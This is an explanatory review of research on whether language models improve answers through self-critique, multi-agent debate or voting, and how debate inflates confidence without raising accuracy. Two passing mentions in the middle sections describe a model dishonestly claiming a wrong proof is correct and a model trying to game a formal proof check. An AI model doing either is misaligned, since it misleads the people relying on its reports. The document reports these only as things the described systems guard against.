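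On the 709 maths items, accuracy after revising was between 2.0 points lower and 0.4 points higher than after answering again. Only the largest drop, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was statistically significant. In a smaller test with newer models, accuracy fell from 96.8% on the first pass to 96.4% after revision for GPT-5-mini, and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Human crowdworkers given the same instructions improved from 83% to 88%, so revision can improve answers on this task.

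The paper states that revision never significantly beat answering again, but its own results contain an exception. On 250 questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering again, a small but significant gain (p = 0.002).

The prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, so a tendency to defend work the model recognises as its own would not explain the poor results.

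Tao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect self-correction to fail. A model's first answer depends only on the question and the model's random sampling, so it adds no information about the correct answer beyond what the question contains. They conclude that revision without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a solver can be uncertain without lacking information. A maths problem usually contains everything needed to determine its answer, and the solver is unsure only because some of the work remains undone. Checking an answer does part of that work, so it can reduce uncertainty without new information. Whether a model checks its answers well enough to help is an empirical question.

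The clearest evidence that some models do comes from Stav and colleagues, who tested five models without tools or outside feedback. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model must make each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one is easy. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives percentages of all questions:

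| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT, wrong to right | SAT, right to wrong | HLE accuracy | HLE, wrong to right | HLE, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 17.9 | 0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
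| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 3.0 | 0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On SAT, Mistral Large kept 94% of its right answers and corrected half of its wrong ones. Random changes would not produce this pattern, so the model could almost certainly tell right answers from wrong ones. The strong claim that models can't correct themselves without outside feedback is therefore false.

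On HLE, by contrast, Claude Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. This looks more like answering again from scratch than finding errors. Its small net gain could be chance, though the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini Flash Lite were statistically significant. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with the first answer, not with a separate second attempt or a vote, so we can't tell from their HLE results whether the critique itself helped.

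Self-critique is also hardly necessary for SAT, because a short program can check an assignment perfectly. Stav and colleagues also tested self-correction on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, which provides more useful evidence. They had two other models rate how easily answers to each task could be checked, and self-correction tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). Tasks rated low for both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning needed, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss.

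*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also reports that self-correction can improve accuracy, but the methods it covers include external feedback and extra training as well as unaided review.

### What it means that most changed answers are wrong

Nilayam and colleagues found that 65% to 89% of the answers changed during self-correction were wrong. Across both self-correction and peer debate, the range was 53% to 94%. They tested mostly models from 2025 and turned off extended reasoning for Gemini, so newer reasoning models might do better.

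They count any changed answer as a "detection". But they acknowledge that a model can also change its answer because it made a mistake while recalculating, or because its output varies from run to run. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model goes wrong after identifying an error.

Even if most of a model's changed answers are wrong, the changes may not have lowered its accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. If a model changed only wrong answers and 80% of its new answers were still wrong, the other 20% would raise its accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues predict that more passes can't improve expected accuracy while most changes are wrong. One of their own debate runs contradicts this. GPT-4.1's accuracy on competition maths rose by 8.5 points even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong.

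The key figure is how many right answers the model spoils, but the paper's numbers for this are inconsistent. It reports that under 2% of all changes were to right answers. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 126, and about 43 of the new answers were right. Each of those 43 must have replaced a wrong answer, because every question has one correct option. Accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so the model must have spoiled at least about as many answers as it corrected, which is roughly a third of all its changes.

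### When looking for faults spoils right answers

Asking a model to find fault with its own answers can backfire. Tanveer's self-reviewer, for example, rejected about a third of the right answers. The wording of the request can be part of the cause. Tao and colleagues had models rate 908 film reviews from 1 to 10 for positivity, then showed them the earlier rating and asked them to agree or disagree. All five models did worse than when they rated the reviews again from scratch. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average squared error was 2.05 after revision, against 1.59 without it. A more neutral prompt, which asked for a change only if the model identified a specific error, led to far fewer revisions and reduced the loss in accuracy, but didn't eliminate it.

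Stav and colleagues tested five models on Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue and another guesses the target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly. A model that changes nearly every answer isn't selecting the ones that need changing, so the revision rate is worth checking even when the correct answers are unknown.

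Newer critic models also reject correct answers. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 geometry problems and proposed answers without the reasoning behind them. When GPT-5.4 rejected an answer with high confidence, it was right 78.4% of the time, so about a fifth of its confident rejections were of correct answers. The paper describes this as falsely rejecting about a fifth of correct answers, but the share of all correct answers that it rejected could be much larger or smaller. GPT-5.4 wasn't reviewing its own work here, but a model that checks its own answer by solving the problem again faces the same difficulty.

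### Making a model a better checker

Training can improve a model's verdicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own maths solutions. At each training step, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference. The model then judged a selection that was half right and half wrong. It earned a reward only for verdicts that matched the labels, not for solving the problems.

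Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training to solve the same kind of problems. They then had every model judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model size (parameters) | Verdict accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

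The smallest model improved most. At 7 billion parameters, training to verify beat training to solve by less than one point, so the advantage may be even smaller for larger models. Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in verification, but in this test it did help the largest model verify. The results don't include the share of judged solutions that were right or separate scores for right and wrong solutions, so we can't work out how often a solution these models approve is right.

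Learning to verify also taught the models to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to verify averaged 38.4% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

Phan and colleagues tried to strengthen error-finding without training. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations when it recovered from a planted error and when it answered after sound reasoning. They call this difference v the critique vector, and added a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer of the model:

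h_new = h + αv

Adding the vector v with a positive α made the models better at identifying mistakes, while a negative α made them worse. Adding v also improved final accuracy when the models had extra time to reason. But v comes from planted errors, and the models rarely recovered from errors they made themselves, so v may help less with the errors that matter in practice.

Another approach addresses the false alarms of a critic told to find fault by checking each objection before counting it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVERIFY, a system for checking mathematical solutions in which one step proposes possible errors and a second checks whether they are real. It is meant to reject more wrong solutions while rejecting very few right ones. It worked on three maths benchmarks, and training the second step improved it further.

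Some laboratories also include self-checking in their instructions for writing proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how Nvidia's Nemotron models were prepared for olympiad problems, includes a prompt that ranks possible responses. The lowest rank goes to a wrong solution that the model claims is correct, whether dishonestly or because it did not check carefully. This ranking gives the model a reason to admit doubt, but we would need to compare the model's claims with the ground truth to know whether it does.

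### What outside information adds

Reflection can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Tayal and colleagues make this point about gaps in knowledge generally. For example, if a model gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty, rereading the sentence may not reveal the error, and a second answer may just be another plausible year. A retrieved document could supply the correct year if it is reliable and about the right treaty.

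A test run helps in a different way, by showing what a program does rather than what the model predicts it will do. The model still has to interpret the result, and Tayal and colleagues warn that it may receive an accurate error message but attribute the error to the wrong part of the program.

Chen, Wang and Qu found that almost every new refinement system in their survey of 1,250 papers bases its critique on an external signal, such as a test run, a document search or a formal solver. Papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

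Outside checks can also catch an error before it spreads. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), an automatic checker examines a model's reasoning as the model writes it. When it detects an error, the system deletes the last few tokens and inserts a correction. Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time, and the system deleted 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average, depending on the model. The method helped models recover from errors that the checker could detect, but it could not detect errors in ordinary prose.

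The strictest checks apply to formal proofs. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system that must write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A separate program confirms that the theorem matches the original problem statement, limits which assumptions the proof may use and checks the proof itself. The system counts a maths problem as solved only if this program accepts the proof, regardless of the model reviewer's verdict. The reviewer still looks for cases where the model has misunderstood the problem or is trying to game the check.

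## Does discussion among models beat a vote over separate answers?

Peer debate is usually more accurate than one answer from one model. It is rarely much more accurate than a vote over independent answers, which takes less compute. The main exceptions are questions on which the first answers disagree.

Agents in a debate (copies of one model, or different models) can read each other's reasoning and look for mistakes, while a vote only counts their answers. If the agents are at all good at finding mistakes, debate should beat a vote over the same number of answers. The comparison therefore tests whether agents check each other's claims or only combine their answers.

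### Five agents, seven benchmarks

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran the comparison with teams of five agents, all copies of the same small model. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school maths (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies is more helpful or harmless. The agents either voted straight away or first read each other's answers and revised their own. The table gives average accuracy:

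| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting won with far fewer answers. A round here is one exchange, in which every agent reads the others and revises, so two rounds bring the debate to 15 answers against five for the vote. (Some researchers count the first answers as round one, so their "two rounds" means a single exchange.)

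For Qwen, though, voting's average lead of 3.1 points depends on one benchmark. On 100 arithmetic questions, voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%, a gap that alone adds 3.3 points to the average across seven benchmarks. On the other six, debate was slightly ahead, 73.4% to 73.2%. The case for voting is stronger with Llama, where it won on five of the seven benchmarks and still led by 2.5 points without arithmetic.

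The result also depends on how answers are extracted for scoring. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K by voting and 88.7% by debate. When they used the extraction rule from the original peer-debate paper by Du and colleagues, it scored 67.0% by voting and 75.3% by debate. That rule misses some correct answers and marks them wrong, so part of the early evidence for debate may reflect answers that were easier to extract rather than more accurate.

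In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and with three GPT-4 agents, fully connected debate and voting were within about 1.5 points of each other.

### Matching the amount of computation

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found debate slightly more accurate than voting. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best vote, over ten answers, reached 68.7%, and the best debate, with four agents and one exchange, reached 70.0%.

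Debate's lead of 1.3 points is 13 questions in 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Each score is also the best of several configurations tested on the same questions. Debate had more chances of a lucky high score because it has two settings to vary, the number of agents and the number of rounds, while voting has only the number of answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that debate is better, though it does count against debate being clearly worse. Debate was always most accurate with a single exchange rather than more rounds, including on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

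A related method, mixture of agents, did even better, reaching 71.4% accuracy. Several models answer, another layer of models reads those answers and writes new ones, and after a few layers a single model writes the final answer without a vote. But when 8-billion-parameter models wrote the earlier answers and the 70B model wrote only the last one, accuracy was 52.9%, below the 64.3% that the 70B model scored alone. The 70B model evidently could not reliably tell good reasoning from bad, since reading weaker models' work lowered its score by 11 points.

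The broadest comparison is Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They ran 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. Three agents answered and then revised twice, and the competing vote used nine separate answers:

| | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
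| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Voting beat debate on CommonsenseQA, and only that difference is too large to put down to chance. The two methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total, including the text that agents read.

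Ferreira and colleagues initially found that debate trailed voting by 1.8 points, but most of that gap came from agents returning empty answers, which counted as wrong. Some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, and after a few turns the transcript filled the space available for input and output. When they reran the affected cases with more space, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. Any experiment with long debates needs a check for empty answers.

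Voting beat debate even among different models, which might be expected to gain more from debate because they make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models. Voting scored 1.0 point higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6. Some weaker teams beat their best member by at least 10 points after a debate, but in those cases voting gained 16.4 points on average and debate gained 13.5. Mixing models therefore helped even without discussion. The one exception was teams of five agents that included the weakest of four models twice, which scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU by debating, though this was one of many comparisons.

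Giving copies of a model different characters to play didn't make debate more accurate either. Three nearly identical characters lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with no characters. More varied characters lowered it somewhat less.

Ferreira and colleagues also had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, and three judge models checked each factual claim against a reference article. Of the claims the judges could check, 54.6% were right in single biographies, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% in a pool of nine separate biographies. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that reading other agents' biographies hurts accuracy. That doesn't follow, because the agents that wrote single biographies hadn't read others either, and their biographies were slightly less accurate than the debated ones. The pool's higher accuracy more likely comes from the pooling.

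### Replacing the peers' reasoning with irrelevant text

If agents benefit from each other's arguments, replacing those arguments with irrelevant text should make the debate worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten copies of a small model. The agents gave a first answer and then revised it twice, reading their peers' reasoning about the same problem, reasoning about unrelated problems, or only their own previous answer. Every condition ended with a vote.

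| Benchmark and model | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

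GSM-Hard consists of grade-school problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult academic subjects. Debate never came first, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The first row is the most reliable because it comes from 1,017 problems, while the others come from 100 each. In that row, reasoning about the wrong problem helped more than reasoning about the right one.

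Bertalanič and Fortuna don't conclude that the content of the unrelated text was useless. It was coherent worked maths, and an agent might have picked up a calculation method or a way of setting out its answer. The debate condition also gave agents little to examine, since each saw only about 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning and could write at most 350 tokens per turn on GSM-Hard. This comparison is between three kinds of revision, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats a plain vote over the ten first answers.

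Improvement from round to round is poor evidence that discussion works. When Qwen agents debated GSM-Hard problems, they corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers from one round to the next and abandoned 6.9% of their right ones. If half the answers were right, accuracy would rise by about 6 percentage points in the next round. But teams whose agents reread only their own work ended with higher accuracy, so much of the improvement during a debate may come from trying the problem again.

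### Why further rounds may add nothing

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical explanation based on a model in which agents only count answers. A question has K possible answers, and answer 1 is right. For each answer k, an agent holds a positive number α⁽ᵏ⁾ that works like a count of the evidence for that answer. S is the sum of the agent's K numbers.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, and the larger the counts, the closer its draws stay to their proportions. The agent then picks an answer using the probabilities it drew. Averaged over both steps, it gives answer k with probability α⁽ᵏ⁾ / S. Its belief in the right answer is therefore

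p = α⁽¹⁾ / S

In each exchange the agent reads n answers, its own among them, and adds 1 to the count of an answer each time that answer appears. If c of the n answers are right, its new belief is

p′ = (α⁽¹⁾ + c) / (S + n)

Now suppose that the agents who wrote those answers hold, on average, the same belief p. Copies of one model that all read each other satisfy this condition, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. The expected number of right answers is then np. Since α⁽¹⁾ = pS,

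E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

The expected belief after the exchange equals the belief before it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler may win or lose any round, but playing more rounds doesn't raise the expected total.

For example, take an agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Its belief is 6/10, or 60%. It reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right:

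| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6/15 = 40.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 7/15 = 46.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 8/15 = 53.3% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 9/15 = 60.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 10/15 = 66.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 11/15 = 73.3% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 60%. But the total count has grown from 10 to 15, so new answers move the agent's belief less. Five right answers would raise a belief of 6/10 to 73%, but one of 9/15 only to 70%. As the rounds go on, each agent's belief settles near whatever value the early answers happened to produce.

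The same example shows why a vote taken after the debate can be slightly worse than one taken before it. Five separate answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, give a right majority 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, all five agents have read the same answers and hold the same new belief. Averaging the chance of a right majority over the rows of the table gives 67.5%. A shared fall in belief from 60% to 53% lowers that chance by 12 points, while a rise to 67% raises it by only 11. By then the debate has used ten answers, while a plain vote over nine separate answers is right 73% of the time.

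If agents drift neither towards the truth nor away from it, something must push them towards it for debate to improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues tried using the majority answer for this. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised Qwen's average accuracy, and the second reached 76.3% after two rounds, just below the 76.9% from voting without debate. A third version used the ground truth to stop agents from changing right answers, and reached 82.9% after five rounds. The ground truth isn't available in practice, but the result shows how much accuracy a debate could gain if agents stopped abandoning right answers.

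### What the counting model leaves out

In this model, each answer adds 1 to its count, regardless of whether it is right or what argument comes with it. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that arguments provide no evidence, which is the point in dispute. An answer with a visible mistake, like the stray subtraction in the chest puzzle, should count for less than one with a sound calculation.

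Even a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would change the result. Suppose a right answer in the worked example adds 1.5 to its count, because its reasoning tends to look better, while a wrong answer still adds 1. The expected belief after one exchange then rises from 60% to about 63%, and it would rise again in later exchanges. If wrong answers came with more persuasive arguments, it would fall instead.

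In real debates, average accuracy does change between rounds, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Choi and colleagues describe their agents' average accuracy as essentially flat across rounds. That was true on some benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% after the first exchange to 40% after the fifth. Their curves also start after the first exchange, so they leave out some of the largest changes. A Qwen agent working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but after one exchange the average agent got only 54% right. Llama's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 68% working alone to 72% after one exchange.

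Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. In ten teams of different models, accuracy was 84.6% for a vote over the first answers and 87.2% after one exchange, with no further gain through five rounds. Discussion can therefore improve on the initial answers, but adding more separate answers to a vote improves accuracy about as much.

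Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as a baseline that some debates beat. To test whether arguments contain usable evidence, they took questions on which a team's first answers included both a right and a wrong one, and changed only the text that one agent read from its peers. They removed every statement of the final answer from pairs of right and wrong arguments, and matched the two arguments in each pair for length.

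For both models and both benchmarks, agents gave the right answer a higher probability after reading an argument for it than after reading an argument for a wrong answer. That alone doesn't show that they could judge the arguments. A reader who believed every argument would do the same, since an argument can point to its answer without stating it.

A second, more informative measurement compared the effect of each argument with that of neutral text. The right argument helped more than the wrong one hurt, again for both models and both benchmarks, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Models that followed all arguments equally would not be expected to show this difference, so these two, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, seem to have had some ability to tell good reasoning from bad. However, each test used only 50 debates, and some of the intervals came close to zero.

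### Where a gain over voting comes from

Whether such an ability improves the final result depends on how often the first vote is wrong and what the debate does to votes that are right. Zhao and colleagues divide questions into three groups by the agents' first answers:

- The majority answer is right. Call the share of such questions v.
- The majority answer is wrong, but at least one agent has the right answer. Call this share h.
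- No agent has the right answer. Call this share m.

Suppose the debate recovers a share r of the second group, finds the right answer for a share i of the third, and spoils a share l of the first. Its gain over a vote on the first answers is

gain = h × r + m × i − v × l

This is an identity, so it holds for any method of reaching a final answer, whatever the reason the method works or fails. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for a team of four agents derived from Qwen3-4B, on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU:

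| First answers | Questions | What the debate did |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 217 | Spoiled 6 (2.8%) |
| Majority wrong, one or more agents right | 35 | Recovered 16 (45.7%) |
| No agent right | 48 | Found 2 (4.2%) |

Debate gained 16 + 2 − 6 = 12 questions, raising accuracy by 4.0 points, from 72.3% to 76.3%. Recovering nearly half of the right minority answers is impressive, but the gain would have vanished if debate had spoiled 18 of the 217 right majorities (about 8%) instead of 6. As with self-critique, the better the first answers are, the fewer right ones debate can spoil before it lowers accuracy.

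The identity compares the debate with a vote over the same four first answers. A vote over more answers would also recover some right answers that were in the minority among those four. A positive gain therefore shows that discussion helped, but not that it was the best use of the extra computation.

It also helps explain why later rounds add so little in practice. Zhao and colleagues tracked four kinds of team on five benchmarks:

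| | First answers | After three exchanges | After five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents agree | 66.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| At least one agent is right | 84.0% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Majority vote is right | 76.1% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

After five exchanges, the vote's accuracy had risen by about 2 points, but the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly had fallen by almost 5 points. The agents had discarded more correct minority answers than they had turned into majorities. By then the correct answer was in the minority on only about 1% of questions, so further discussion could recover very few. Unlike the counting model, this explanation doesn't require arguments to be worthless. Agents may use good arguments in the first exchange or two and then run out of disagreements.

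Zhao and colleagues tried to supply more right answers to begin with. They added small random changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to create hundreds of slightly different copies. They then chose teams of four whose right answers covered as many practice questions as possible, either using the ground truth or using agreement among the copies as a substitute. The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of test questions:

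| | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 answers, original model | 71.6% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary debate, original model | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Debate, team chosen by agreement | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Vote over 20 answers, altered copies | 75.5% | 60.7% |
| Debate, team chosen with ground truth | 77.0% | 62.6% |

The chosen teams also beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points in five repeated runs. Those runs didn't include voting, so the evidence that debate beats voting comes from the single run in the table.

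That evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 2.5 points of ordinary debate's 3.2-point lead over voting on Qwen3-4B come from one subject, labelled "Moral", with 60 questions. Debate got 30 of them right and voting 18, a 20-point difference. Those 60 questions make up an eighth of the average, the same share as the 739 questions from the AMC 12, a US maths competition. The subject's scores were also unstable. Ordinary debate scored 50% in the main run but averaged 67.7% in the repeats.

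With every question weighted equally, Qwen3-4B got 1,358 of 1,685 questions right using ordinary debate and 1,325 using voting, a lead of 2.0 points for debate. Without the "Moral" questions, the lead is 1.3 points. On OLMo-3-7B it is only 0.5 points, and debate did worse than voting on both maths benchmarks. These results make a small advantage for debate plausible, but not a general advantage of 3 points.

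### Debating only when the first answers disagree

If debate risks overturning correct majorities, it makes sense to debate only when there is no majority. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) examined this in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, using Llama 3.1 8B and 300 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark in which each answer requires combining several facts. They compared a vote over three answers with a debate in which two agents argued and a moderator gave the final answer.

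| Three separate answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Debate helped | Debate hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | about 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debate helped at a similar rate in all three groups, but the rate of harm differed. When all three answers differed, the vote was right only 16% of the time, so debate had few correct answers to overturn. Debating only those questions and voting on the rest gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for always debating and 40.3% for always voting. With Ministral 3 8B, the same rule beat the better of always debating and always voting by 1.7 points. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

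Hu and colleagues emphasise that choosing questions for debate by disagreement misses some that debate would help, because all three answers can agree and be wrong. They report that such cases make up 66% of those in which debate helped, but their counts for Llama give only about 36% (17 of 47). Their basic point still holds. When the answers were unanimous, debate corrected about 17 wrong ones and made 18 right ones wrong, and the vote could not be used to predict which would happen.

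The comparison also favors debate because, although both methods had the same limit of 960 generated tokens, the debates on MuSiQue used several times as many tokens as the votes did. When three separate answers all differ, using those extra tokens to generate more answers might well produce a majority.

Debate looks more promising in a test of stronger models on hard questions. Jiang, Shahout and colleagues (2026), in *SVR-MAD*, gave olympiad maths problems to six agents and kept only those on which the six didn't all agree. Their method selects the agent that seems most likely to be right, has it read the answers of agents that disagree, and records whether it keeps its own answer. An agent's survival rate is

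(times it kept its answer − times it changed it) / number of challenges

If the rate is high enough, the system accepts that agent's answer. Otherwise it tries another agent, and if none qualifies within a fixed number of challenges, it takes a vote. With GPT-OSS-120B, the system was right on 42.8% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for a vote over the six first answers. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 41.5% and 31.8%.

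The survival rate seems to provide information that a count of answers can't. On problems that only one of the six agents had solved, the agent with the best survival rate was right 47% to 49% of the time. Majority voting can't pick a right answer that only one agent gave unless that answer wins a tie. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can also keep wrong answers when challenged, so an answer that survives a challenge isn't necessarily right.

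The method used 1.8 times as many tokens as the vote with GPT-OSS-120B and 4.5 times as many with DeepSeek-V3.1. A vote over more answers would be a fairer comparison.

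## Does confidence rise even when correctness does not?

After a debate, models usually state higher confidence and agree with each other more, even when they are no more accurate. This matters because people and automated systems use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check again.

Researchers measure confidence in three ways:

- Stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "90% sure".
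- Agreement is how many of the models give the same answer.
- Answer probability is the probability the model computes for the words of its answer.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Researchers test this by grouping answers by confidence and counting the right ones in each group. They also use summary scores such as the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence gets 0.25. Another summary score, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence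 than every wrong one.

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions before and after debating them with two others:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident 50 answers | says 60%, 60% right | says 80%, 64% right |
| More confident 50 answers | says 80%, 80% right | says 100%, 76% right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Questions on which all three models agree | 50% | 95% |
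| Average answer probability | 75% | 97% |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.57 |

All three kinds of confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The Brier score is now about what the model would get by giving 50% confidence every time. Its more confident answers are still right somewhat more often, so its confidence can help rank the answers, although the confidence values are much too high.

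Real models can start with much worse calibration than this. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that answers given with 60–70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those given with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with correctness. The AUROC still improved from 0.535 to 0.606, so the debate made confidence slightly more informative.

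### Seven judges who come to agree

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tracked agreement among seven models from seven providers as they judged whether programs were correct. A full set of tests supplied the ground truth. The models first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, they read the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning, then voted again.

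One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, and after three rounds it was 99.3%. The accuracy of the majority verdict went from 91.8% to 92.4%. These figures cover the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

| Vote | Before debate | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 107 | 267 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 22 |
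| Split, majority right | 160 | 2 |
| Split, majority wrong | 16 | 0 |

Shu emphasises that unanimous errors nearly tripled and that, before the debate, split votes had given warning of two-thirds of the errors. But the warning was weak, because 60% of all votes were split, and the majority was wrong on 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones at that stage. Unanimous verdicts were about as reliable after the debate (92.4% right) as before it (93.0%), but there were far more of them.

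The loss is probably greater on harder programs. Shu started with 600 programs, and the judges had disagreed much more often on those that dropped out because of unreadable replies. Across all 600, the first majority was right on 65.3% of 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest. A 4–3 vote was therefore a useful reason to run more tests, but by the second round of debate no 4–3 votes remained among the programs Shu could follow.

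Much of the new agreement didn't depend on discussion. When Shu asked the judges to take a second look without any information about the others, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6% on a set of 280 programs, about 80% of the rise that the full debate produced. Showing the judges each other's verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5% of the full debate's rise.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a small model questions on which their first answers differed. After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when each copy only reconsidered its own answer.

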